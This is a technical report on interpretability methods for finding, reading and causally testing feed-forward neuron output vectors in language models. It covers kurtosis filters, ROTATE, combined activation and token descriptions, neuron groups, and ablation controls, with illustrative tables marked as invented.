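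In a gated model, the sign of the skew is as arbitrary as the sign of the static scores, so skew alone doesn't show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens. Kurtosis is the safer filter for these models because it doesn't depend on the sign.

#### How well kurtosis picks out known concept vectors

Avrahamy and colleagues tested vocabulary kurtosis on output vectors that other researchers had linked to specific concepts. They compared these with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

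Kurtosis clearly separates the two groups, but these figures show that it has limits when used alone. Keeping the top 10% of neurons by kurtosis in the relevant layers of Llama-2-7B would lose about half of the known concept vectors and still leave more than 17,000 neurons, only about 50 of them known concept vectors. Some of the others may be good vectors that nobody has catalogued. Kurtosis is useful for narrowing a search or breaking ties between candidates, but it doesn't show which word a vector promotes.

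The test is also partly circular. The known concept vectors were chosen because their top tokens formed a clear theme, and a vector with a few dominant tokens is more likely to produce a clear theme.

Avrahamy and colleagues then tracked median kurtosis over OLMo-2-7B's 4 trillion tokens of training. It started near zero, as expected from random weights, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, so high kurtosis is something a model learns. By the end, it was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and other model families had a similar pattern across layers. A single kurtosis threshold for the whole model will therefore exclude most of the early layers, so a percentile within each layer is better for comparing layers.

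### How Hong and colleagues selected concept vectors

The known concept vectors come from *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* by Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025). Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget a topic. The researchers needed vectors that clearly belonged to one topic so they could check whether the knowledge had really left the weights. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), describes how they selected these vectors from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and from OLMo-7B, which each have 352,256 output vectors.

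1. In each layer, they sorted the vectors by their average score across the whole vocabulary and excluded 30%.
2. GPT-4 read the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they centred on a specialised topic. Vectors with a rating above 0.85 stayed in.
3. The researchers read the remaining lists themselves and kept the vectors with a clear and specific concept. They used only middle and upper layers, because concepts in early layers tended to be general, such as Italian culture, or grammatical, such as plural verbs.
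4. They damaged each vector and checked whether the model could still answer questions about the concept.

After the third step, they had 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo. One vector in layer 20 of Llama has "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand" among its top tokens, and one in layer 25 of OLMo has "Olympics", "medal" and "Tokyo".

For the final check, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of each candidate vector and left the other weights unchanged. They compared the model's answers before and after adding the noise, using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. The test used ten questions GPT-4 had written about the vector's concept, as well as questions about five other concepts. A vector passed if the scores for its own concept and the others differed by more than 0.2. This left 105 vectors in Llama, between layers 12 and 27, and 180 in OLMo,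 between layers 8 and 28. About a fifth of the Llama candidates and a quarter of the OLMo candidates failed, even though GPT-4 and the researchers had both approved their token lists.

The check is stronger evidence than a readable list, but it doesn't fully confirm what the vector promotes. The model multiplies both the vector and the noise by the neuron's activation, so if a neuron is active mainly on questions about Harry Potter, the noise will mainly disrupt those answers, whatever the original vector contributed. Setting the activation to zero would be easier to interpret because it would remove the vector without adding anything.

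The first step has a more basic problem. Hong and colleagues treat a vector's average score as a sign of how strongly it promotes a specific concept, but this average has no effect on the model's predictions, which is why centring removes it. The step may therefore have discarded many good vectors. The procedure also reads only the top of each projection. Both models are gated, so a vector can promote the tokens at the bottom too.

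Neither problem casts doubt on the vectors that passed, but they mean that 105 is not an estimate of how many concept vectors Llama-2-7B has. Hong and colleagues say that their collection is incomplete. They also found similar vectors for Harry Potter, McDonald's and the Olympics in five other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

Their procedure starts with vectors and discovers the concepts. For someone who starts with a concept, they suggest listing related keywords, finding the vector that gives those tokens the highest probabilities, and applying the same check. This version needs no cut-off on the score because it keeps only the best vector, and only if that vector passes the check.

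### Tokens that distort the selection

Glitch tokens with extremely long directions can easily distort the results of rules based on a vector's column. Suppose a vector's scores for 100,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so its excess kurtosis is zero. If a single glitch token scores 30, the excess kurtosis rises to about 8, and the vector looks specialised although it has no theme. Glitch tokens affect the order of vectors in another token's row only slightly, through the average direction used for centring.

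Leaving out known glitch tokens, as Avrahamy and colleagues did, avoids this. Using cosine similarity, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their kurtosis figures, also prevents long vectors from dominating. A quick test is to recompute a candidate's kurtosis without its most extreme token and see whether the value drops sharply.

To find the tokens that rank high for many neurons, one can count how many of the vectors' top-30 lists each token appears in. In Llama, the average token appears in 107 lists, so one that appears in several thousand is suspect. If the target is such a token, a rule based on its rank within each column will return thousands of vectors.

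To account for directions that many tokens share, *Reader--Writer Coupling* finds the main directions of the unembedding matrix by singular value decomposition and removes the first one, four or eight from each output vector before projecting it. It compares the resulting lists with those from the ordinary projection. Without centring, the first direction is usually close to the average token direction, so removing it has much the same effect as centring. Removing more directions is riskier because they may carry real distinctions between words. If a vector promotes drinks in all four versions, the shared directions probably aren't the cause.

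The same paper summarises each list by how common its tokens are in ordinary text, which helps expose vectors that respond to frequency rather than meaning. Geva and colleagues found groups of such vectors when they examined scores beyond their thresholds of ±10 and ±5. Groups in the upper layers promoted rare tokens, and groups spread across all layers promoted common ones such as stopwords. These groups made up only 1.7% of GPT-2's vectors and 1.1% of the Wikipedia model's, but they accounted for the extreme scores. In the 24-layer GPT-2, 1.7% is about 1,700 vectors, more than enough to fill the top of a ranking for a very rare or very common word. Subtracting each vector's average score for tokens of similar frequency, instead of its average for the whole vocabulary, should lower these vectors in the ranking.

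### Reporting a selection

The right cut-off depends on the purpose. If an experiment will test each candidate, a lenient cut-off only adds some work, but a claim about how many vectors a model has for a word needs a strict one. In either case, readers need enough information to judge how much the result depends on the cut-off. The following example uses invented numbers.

| What to report | Example |
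|---|---|
| Score | Dot product of " tea" with the output vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, with the gain folded in and the token directions centred |
| Rule | More than 5 standard deviations from the layer's mean, in either direction |
| Number kept | 24 of 458,752 |
| Random vectors of the same lengths | 1.5 kept on average over 100 runs |
| 1,000 tokens of similar frequency | Median of 11 kept |
| Other cut-offs | 43 kept at 4.5 standard deviations, 15 at 5.5 |
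| Excluded | Known glitch tokens, before reading the lists |

By these figures, chance might explain about 1.5 of the 24 vectors, or 6%, and " tea" has about twice as many vectors as a typical word of its frequency. The number kept changes a lot with the cut-off, so "24 tea neurons" would be a misleading summary. A conclusion such as "most of them are in the last third of the model" is safer if it also holds for the 15 and 43 vectors kept at the other cut-offs.

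The researcher should choose the cut-off rule before reading any token lists. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop where the lists stop making sense, which is an unreliable cut-off because people find concepts even in random vectors.

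## Reading the list: do the top tokens show one concept?

A search produces a token list for each candidate vector, and someone must then decide whether the list shows a concept. Some lists are easy to read, such as that of a GPT-2 vector whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Many are harder to read, and even a clear list may show only part of what the vector promotes.

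### What annotators found in 2022

In their annotation study, Geva and colleagues measured how often people can find a theme in a vector's top tokens. They drew ten output vectors at random from each layer of GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model, and graduate students in natural language processing read each vector's top 30 tokens. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and classified each pattern as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. The Wikipedia model has many names in its vocabulary, so names were a third class for that model.

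| | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors read | 120 | 160 |
| Top tokens that fit a pattern | 37% | 55.1% |
| Range across layers | 20–65% | 40–70% |
| Patterns per vector | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Top tokens that fit a pattern, random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Top tokens that fit a pattern, whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| The same, without stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The students found patterns at every depth, and most of the patterns were semantic. Each layer's figure comes from only ten vectors, so some of the variation between layers is probably due to chance.

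The random vectors' lists contained about half a pattern each on average. In the Wikipedia model, these patterns consisted entirely of names. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered more of the tokens for real vectors than for random ones, while syntactic patterns covered about 12% for both. A list of plurals, or of words that start with the same letters, is therefore weak evidence that a GPT-2 vector has a particular function, and a list of drinks is much better evidence. These comparisons are rough, because there were only ten random vectors and the paper doesn't mention whether the students knew which lists were random. A reader can guard against the same problem by mixing random vectors' lists in with the candidates' and reading them all without knowing which is which.

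Even so, Geva and colleagues think they undercounted the concepts. The students saw the tokens without context, and many of the tokens were rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as a list of European villages near rivers, also require special knowledge to recognize.

Geva et al.'s published example of an annotated list shows how an annotator can miss a token. The vector is in layer 6 of the Wikipedia model, and the annotator assigned 24 of its 30 tokens to positions and directions, including "front", "rear", "aft" and "upstream", but left out "hind", which fits the pattern. For this model, the students also received a short description of each token from a dictionary or Wikipedia, and the one for "hind" described a fish. The annotator also wrongly counted naming as a second pattern, although only "Name", "name" and "surname" belong to it and the rules required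 four tokens.

The work took an average of 8.5 minutes per vector. At that rate, reading the top 50 candidates from a search would take about seven hours.

The study also tested whether a whole layer's output is easier to read than a single vector. The students read ten outputs per layer, each the sum of all the layer's vectors for one input. In GPT-2, 46% of the top tokens fit a pattern, but most of these were stopwords or punctuation. Without them, only 11.8% fit a pattern, a lower share than for random vectors. A layer's output mixes contributions from hundreds of neurons, so its top tokens often have no common theme. Geva and colleagues give this as their main reason for reading the vectors one at a time.

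### Polysemantic neurons

The averages of 1.1 and 1.5 patterns per vector cover only the top 30 tokens, and a vector may promote other concepts further down its list. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they carry several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons have to represent more than one. The " though" neuron in GPT-2 Large isn't an example of polysemanticity, because the other word it promotes, " however", has almost the same meaning.

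Here is an invented vector with two concepts, in a model with about 128,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Static score | Rank in the vector's list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words for drinks | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1–40 |
| 12 months | about 0.6 | 41–52 |
| All others | −0.5 to 0.5 | 53 and below |

The vector promotes " March" more than almost any other word, even though its top 30 tokens are all drinks and suggest a single concept. It might rank near the top of a search for " March", but someone who then read those 30 tokens would probably discard it as a false result.

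To avoid this mistake, one can also print the tokens ranked just above and below the target in each candidate's list. For the invented vector, the tokens around " March" would be the other months. If these tokens are unrelated to the target, the score is more likely to be an accident.

### ROTATE: splitting a vector into parts

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, a method for separating the concepts in a polysemantic neuron. It builds on their finding that vectors with one clear concept tend to have high vocabulary kurtosis. A vector that mixes several concepts should have lower kurtosis than each concept has alone. ROTATE uses only the model's weights to search for vectors that are similar to the original but have higher kurtosis. This report uses "parts" for the resulting vectors, which Avrahamy and colleagues call "vocabulary channels".

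#### The procedure

**Reflection.** Take an output vector *v* and a random vector *h* of the same dimension. Reflecting *v* in the plane at right angles to *h* gives a new vector *r*:

*r* = *v* − 2 × (*v* · *h*) / (*h* · *h*) × *h*

The reflection changes the vector's direction but keeps its length. Suppose *v* is (3, 4) and *h* is (−2, 4). Then *v* · *h* is 10 and *h* · *h* is 20, so *r* is (3, 4) − (−2, 4) = (5, 0). If " tea" has the direction (1, 0) and " rain" has (0, 1), the original vector scores 3 for " tea" and 4 for " rain", while the reflected one scores 5 and 0.

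A suitable *h* can turn *v* into any other vector of the same length, so choosing *h* amounts to choosing a new direction. A single reflection is therefore enough for ROTATE, despite its name. A true rotation would combine two reflections, but when Avrahamy and colleagues tried two, the results were virtually identical.

**Optimisation.** ROTATE adjusts *h* step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

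loss = −*λ* × log(1 + kurtosis of *r*'s projection) + 1 − cosine similarity of *r* and *v*

The first term rewards a projection dominated by a few tokens. The rest penalises moving away from the original vector. Without that penalty, the method could return any direction with a sharply peaked projection, even one unrelated to the neuron. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two. At *λ* = 0.3, the best of the three values tested, doubling (1 + kurtosis) lowers the loss by 0.21, enough to offset a 0.21 drop in cosine similarity.

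After ROTATE finds a part, it masks the tokens whose scores are more than four standard deviations from the part's mean. It ignores masked tokens when calculating kurtosis, so the next search has to find something else. Without masking, the method mostly finds the same part again. In a test on Gemma 2, 20 runs without masking accounted for an average of 19% of the original vector's length, compared with 78% with masking.

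ROTATE repeats this process 50 times for each vector, starting from a new random *h* each time. A weighted sum of the 50 parts has a cosine similarity of more than 0.95 with the original vector. The number 50 is fixed in advance, so it isn't an estimate of how many concepts the neuron has. Splitting 100 neurons takes less than half an hour on one graphics card, so the method is practical for the candidates from a search.

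The random starting points make little difference. Avrahamy and colleagues ran the method four times on 50 neurons and matched the parts from different runs. The matched parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and shared most of their top tokens, although the method sometimes found them in a different order.

#### What the parts look like

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ROTATE split one neuron's output vector into parts that include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". These belong together, and the neuron's input vectors have related parts for instructions and loyalty. In Gemma 2 2B, another neuron's output vector has separate parts for riding, parents and machinery, which look more like unrelated concepts.

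Neuron 9,005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B is the most detailed example. It is active on code with comparison operators and on text about positive and negative quantities, where its activation reaches 2.8. Its activation is −4.5 on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The parts of its output vector fall into two groups.

| Sign of the activation | What the parts promote |
|---|---|
| Positive | "negative" and "positive"; closing brackets in code; dashes |
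| Negative | "wasn't" and "didn't"; "until" in several languages; "wait" and "waiting" |

Both groups are loosely related to negation, but they would be useful in very different texts. Someone who read only the top of the raw list would miss the group that goes with this neuron's strongest activations.

#### How well the parts describe the neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. Most tests used the gate vector, because its parts should predict when the neuron is active.

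The faithfulness score is the share of parts whose descriptions correctly predict what activates the neuron, tested on 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't. In the matching test, a language model saw five descriptions and a text that activated the neuron. One described the part that best matched the model's internal state on that text, and the other four came from different neurons. The score is how often the language model chose the right description.

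| Method | Faithfulness | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.46–0.71 | 49–60% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.33–0.49 | 36–49% |
| Random baseline | 0.17–0.25 | 20% |
| Repeatedly taking the next 50 top tokens, Gemma 2 only | 0.10 | 4% |

The autoencoder comparison used the features from large public collections that aligned most closely with each neuron. ROTATE scored higher in every layer tested, but between 42% and 54% of its parts failed the faithfulness test in three of the four layers.

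The last row of the table, the most relevant to someone reading token lists, tests a method that takes the original vector's 50 highest tokens as one part, masks them, takes the next 50, and so on. It did much worse than chance on the matching test, because the language model usually preferred a description from another neuron. Reading further down the raw list is therefore a poor way to find a neuron's other concepts. However, the scores are averages over all the lists, so the first 50 tokens may be more informative than the rest. The comparison also covers only 20 neurons.

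A further test removed single parts from the gate vector. When a text activated the neuron through a particular part, removing that part brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different part left it almost unchanged. Each part therefore controls the neuron's activation on a separate group of texts, at least among the texts that activate the neuron most.

ROTATE also finds tokens that the raw projection wouldn't show. For 20 gate vectors from Gemma 2, 97.1% of the parts' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 in the original vector's list. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to that of randomly chosen tokens.

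#### What this means for output vectors

That median rank means different things for input and output vectors. A gate vector can respond to a concept even if the concept's tokens rank low in its raw list, because the stream at that point contains more than token directions. An output vector's direct effect on a token, however, depends only on the vector's total score for that token. If one part raises " March" by 0.5 and the others together lower it by 0.5, the neuron has no direct effect on " March", even though the token is at the top of one part's list.

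A search for vectors that promote a word should therefore still rank them by the whole vector's static score. ROTATE is more useful afterwards, for sorting a candidate's tokens into groups. The parts it finds in a vector may matter if later layers respond to one of them, but a static score doesn't measure that.

Avrahamy and colleagues ran one test on output vectors. They gave the model a prompt containing several words, each written twice with an arrow between the two copies, and replaced the internal state for the final symbol with a scaled-up output vector. The model then tended to write words related to that vector. When they removed one part of the vector, the words among that part's top 50 tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different part made the same words 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though this varied widely between neurons.

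This shows that one can remove a single part from an output vector without destroying the others, but not that the neuron promotes each of these concepts in ordinary use. The experiment inserted the vector at the first layer, multiplied by up to 400, whereas the neuron normally adds it at a later layer, at a much smaller scale and together with thousands of others.

Avrahamy and colleagues also described whole neurons by combining descriptions of 25 parts from each input vector into a summary of up to 50 words. They compared these summaries with descriptions from methods that use the texts that activate the neuron most, and a language model judged which one better explained a given text. ROTATE's summaries won 63% to 69% of the comparisons against the strongest of these methods on texts that activated the neuron strongly but weren't among its top 100.

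The judging rules may have helped ROTATE, whose summaries often list many themes. A description could win if any one of its themes fit the text, and the judge was told not to penalise it for the others. One ROTATE summary mentions data pipelines, financial assets, alphabets and names containing "ee". On a text about a media player, it lost to a description that mentioned code for media players.

### Adding the texts that activate the neuron

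An output vector's token list shows what the neuron promotes but not when. The texts that activate the neuron can show when, and sometimes they change the interpretation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war. The token list alone suggests that the feature is about armed conflict, but the list and the texts together show that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

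They compared the two kinds of evidence on 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 9,600 features from sparse autoencoders for three models. For each neuron or feature, GPT-4o mini wrote one description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of the vocabulary projection and another from the texts that activated the neuron or feature most.

The input test checked whether sentences written to fit the description activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. For the output test, the researchers clamped the feature at several values and had the model generate short texts. They did the same with two other features, then used a language model to choose which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

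The table shows the results for autoencoder features from the feed-forward layers of two models.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B: input test | Llama 3.1 8B: output test | GPT-2 small: input test | GPT-2 small: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| Top and bottom tokens | 20.2% | 48.2% | 6.3% | 38.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 45.8% | 51.2% | 38.1% |

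The token lists did badly on the input test. An autoencoder feature is inactive on most text, so if a description misses what triggers the feature, the activation is probably zero for both sets of sentences, which counts as a failure. Adding the tokens to the texts improved the input test results in both models, so the tokens contain some information about when a feature is active.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that descriptions based on tokens usually did better on the output test than those based on texts. In the feed-forward layers shown here, however, the difference was small, and in GPT-2 small the token lists were only about five percentage points better than guessing. The test is noisy, and amplifying a single feature in these layers may change the text too little for the judge to recognise it. Results were much better for residual stream features, where the best descriptions matched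 about 66% of the time. Writing separate descriptions from each kind of evidence and joining them worked best on the output test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the two descriptions side by side for 100 features in Gemma 2 2B.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both concern dramatic or suspenseful stories |
| Complementary | 23% | Active on political events, promotes days, weeks and months |
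| Tokens more general than the texts | 23% | The tokens cover birdwatching as a whole |
| No clear relation | 13% | Active on notable places and organisations, promotes words about identity and purpose |

The sample included only features whose descriptions had both passed the tests, so the descriptions probably agree less often among features in general. Even in this sample, the tokens and the texts gave different information more than half the time. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't mean that the token list for a search candidate is wrong.

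Using texts takes more computation because the model has to be run on enough of them. For Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that describing every feed-forward neuron from activating texts takes about 140 times as much computation as using the projection. The difference matters much less with only 50 candidates. The results also depend on the sample, because a neuron may respond to a subject that the texts don't cover.

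### Concepts spread over groups of neurons

Reading one vector at a time assumes that a single vector is the right unit. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that vectors might have new meanings in combination. For example, suppose vector A scores 1 for " tea" and 2 for " rain", and vector B scores 1 for " tea" and −2 for " rain". If both neurons have an activation of 1, together they add 2 to the logit for " tea" and nothing to the logit for " rain", although vector A by itself looks like a vector for rain.

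There are far too many possible combinations to read them all. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, narrow them down by finding neurons that are active together. They run the model on many texts and put a layer's activations in a large table, *A*, with one row per neuron and one column per token position. They then approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

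*A* ≈ *Z* × *Y*

Each column of *Z* defines a group of neurons by giving every neuron a weight. The method sets all but the largest weights to zero, so each group contains relatively few neurons. *Y* records how strongly each group contributes at each position. Its entries can't be negative, so the method has to build the activations by adding groups together. The texts where a group has its highest values in *Y* show what the group responds to.

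To see what a group of neurons promotes, one multiplies each neuron's output vector by its weight in the group, adds the results, and projects the sum onto the vocabulary. The projection works as it does for a single vector because the sum has as many entries as the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues used these projections to describe groups in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

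This is consistent with the 2022 finding that sums of vectors are less readable than single ones. That study added up a whole layer's contributions to one prediction, which mixes every concept active at that position. A group contains only neurons that tend to be active together, so it's more likely to have a theme.

In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified the core neurons and each day's own neurons separately in GPT-2 Large, using the prompt "I think that", and recorded how each day's logit changed. The table shows four of the seven days.

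| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −2.0 | +2.6 |

The core neurons promote every day about equally, so they determine that the next word is a day but not which day. Thursday's own neurons mainly raise the logit for Thursday, while Tuesday's mainly lower the logits for the other days, by 2.2 to 3.3, and raise Tuesday's by only 0.5.

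A search for the token " Tuesday" could easily miss neurons like these, because their scores for " Tuesday" may be low and their token lists may show other days at the bottom rather than Tuesday at the top. It would be better to search by the difference between a neuron's score for " Tuesday" and its average score for the other days. However, the logit changes also include effects that pass through later layers, so the static scores of individual neurons may not show the same pattern.

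The core neurons would probably score well in a search for " Tuesday" and have a clean list of weekdays as their top tokens, but they don't help the model choose Tuesday over Monday. They count as a good result only if the search is for weekdays in general.

Groups have some practical disadvantages compared with single vectors. Finding them requires running the model, and the result depends on the texts and the number of groups the researcher chooses. Shafran and colleagues tested up to 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons, so concepts that are rare in the texts may not get their own group. After a search, one can check which of the returned candidates are active on the same texts and project the sum of their output vectors, each weighted by its typical activation.

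## Testing whether the vectors matter in use

A static score comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't show whether the neuron is active where the word is a likely continuation, or whether the rest of the model outweighs its effect. A vector with a high score and a clear token list is only a candidate, and finding out whether the model uses it requires running the model.

### Why a high score isn't enough

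Here are four invented neurons that a search for " tea" might return in a gated model, with their average activations just before " tea" and in unrelated text. The last column is the static score times the average activation before " tea", ignoring the final normalisation.

| Neuron | Static score for " tea" | Activation before " tea" | Activation elsewhere | Contribution before " tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
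| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Neuron 4 has the lowest static score, but it is the only one that behaves like a neuron for " tea". Neuron 1 is never active in the sample. Neuron 2 lowers the logit of " tea" exactly where " tea" comes next. Neuron 3 raises the logit by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't help the model predict when " tea" comes next.

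*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, so it makes sense to test an inactive candidate on more text about its apparent subject before discarding it.

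Negative activations are also common in models that don't use ReLU. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) ran four models on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. About 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium had negative activations, as did about half of those in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B.

Even a neuron that is active with the expected sign may make no difference to the output. If neuron 4 adds 1.8 to the logit for " tea" and the rest of its layer subtracts 1.8, the layer has no net direct effect on that logit. Later layers can also cancel the neuron's contribution.

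### A test sequence

1. Collect text in which the target word comes next, and unrelated text of a similar kind. Record each candidate's activation at every position.
2. Multiply the activations by the static score and divide by the scale of the final normalisation. This gives the candidate's direct contribution to the logit.
3. Ablate the candidates, separately and together, and measure how much the word's log probability changes.
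4. Clamp each candidate at several values from the range observed in step 1, including negative ones, and check whether the word becomes more or less likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with equally many random neurons from the same layers whose output vectors have similar lengths. Draw many such sets.
6. In every run, also measure the side effects on other words and on ordinary text.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a vector, and clamping tests whether the vector can promote the word at all. A neuron that is never active on real text can pass the clamping test and fail the ablation test. Clamping also exposes a wrong sign, as it did for the "California" neuron. Ablating the candidates together matters because two neurons may have the same effect, and removing only one would then change little.

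#### Zero or the average

Setting an activation to zero is simple, but zero may not be a typical value for the neuron. Neuron 3 in the table has an activation of 2.0 on all text, so zeroing it lowers the logit for " tea" by 1.8 everywhere and makes the neuron look important for the word. Replacing the activation with its average on unrelated text changes nothing, which correctly shows that the neuron doesn't distinguish one text from another.

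*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) looks for neurons connected with a model's remarks, in its written reasoning, that it is being tested. From the start of the prompt to the end of the answer, it fixes each neuron at its average activation over reasoning without such remarks. The method works equally well for neurons that are less active than usual during the remarks.

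Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text regardless of its content, so altering it can disturb every later prediction. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) therefore zeroes neurons at every position except the first.

Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes all its concepts at once. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that all the parts of a neuron's output vector contribute together whenever the neuron is active. If a neuron promotes both drinks and months, ablating it should make the model somewhat worse at predicting months. That doesn't mean the neuron is irrelevant to drinks.

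#### Random neurons for comparison

Removing any set of neurons can make a model slightly worse. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed units linked to syntax, in both attention and feed-forward layers, and accuracy on a grammar test fell by about 3%. Zeroing random units, drawn five different times, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Without this comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 3% drop to the loss of syntax-linked units in particular.

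The study of evaluation awareness matches its random neurons to the selected ones in number and layer, and excludes the 50,000 neurons most linked to the behaviour. A search by dot product favours long output vectors, and removing a long vector changes the residual stream more, whatever its direction, so the random neurons should match the selected ones in vector length too. Matching the activation multiplied by the length is stricter, since it equalises how much each set adds to the stream.

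The number of neurons zeroed also affects the result, so testing several numbers is useful. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the neurons that ranked highest for an emotion, from 2 to 128 per layer. Zeroing the top four in each layer produced most of the effect. However, the study measured the effect on an internal direction that represents the emotion, not on the text the model wrote. For a word search, the word's probability is the better measure.

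The results of a complete test might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Intervention | Probability of " tea" where it comes next | Probability of " coffee" where it comes next | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20.0 |
| Ablate 10 candidates | 22% | 37% | 20.1 |
| Ablate 10 random neurons, average of 50 draws | 39% | 39% | 20.1 |
| The same, largest drop for " tea" | 36% | 37% | 20.3 |

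Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In this example, ablating the candidates lowers the probability of " tea" by 18 percentage points, while ablating a random set lowers it by at most 4. Ablating the candidates affects " coffee" no more than ablating a random set does, so the ten neurons seem fairly specific to " tea".

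### The largest contributions in a running model

Geva and colleagues tested effective scores on both the Wikipedia model and the 24-layer GPT-2, using about 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text. They applied the logit lens before and after a feed-forward layer to find cases where the layer changed the top-ranked token. The table shows the effective scores of the layer's ten largest contributors for the token that rose or fell.

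| Model | Event | Highest score | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token rises to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model | Token rises to first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model | Token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Tokens that rose to first place received a much stronger push upwards than downwards, while tokens that lost first place received about equal pushes in both directions. Geva and colleagues base their conclusion that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion partly on this difference. In the Wikipedia model the averages hardly differ, so the difference appears only in the highest and lowest scores.

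Even when a token was GPT-2's top prediction, one of the ten largest contributing vectors typically lowered the token's logit by 4.9 before the final scaling. A single vector's contribution therefore doesn't predict whether a token will be the top prediction, even if the vector's activation is known.

The comparison with ten random neurons, whose average scores stayed within 0.2 of zero, is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the ten contributors because their contributions were large, and large contributions tend to give almost any token a large score. A stricter control would be the scores the same ten vectors gave to the runner-up.

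The ten largest contributors are 0.24% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. Geva and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size times vector length. By that measure, the top ten typically made up about 5% of the layer's total, about twenty times their share of the neurons, and more than 10% in some layers. The other 4,086 neurons still account for most of the total. Many of their small contributions may cancel out, but if they don't, 4,000 neurons that each add 0.001 to a logit raise it by 4.

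Some vectors have both high scores and large activations but don't affect which word the model predicts. For example, the late-layer groups of vectors that promote rare tokens don't change the ranking of the top candidates. These groups, and those that promote common tokens, were mostly active when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

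The researchers also used the largest contributors to decide when the Wikipedia model could stop computing early. Their rule grouped similar vectors and compared the groups active in each layer with those active in earlier examples where the prediction had settled. The rule gave the same prediction as the full model 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers on average. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states performed about as well. Which vectors contribute most therefore indicates how far a prediction has progressed, but this evidence is correlational because the rule doesn't change any activations.

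### Clamping ten vectors to reduce toxicity

In their toxicity experiment, Geva and colleagues took the ten vectors they had picked by hand for promoting harmless words, all from layers 14 to 23 of GPT-2, and fixed their activations at 3, a relatively high value for the model. They then had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text, and graded the 20-token continuations with the Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector.

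For comparison, Geva et al. also tested two existing methods and a set of ten vectors chosen by an automatic grade. One method, self-debiasing, uses the model itself to identify words that would make the text toxic, then lowers their probabilities. The other, a word filter, bans a list of words.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
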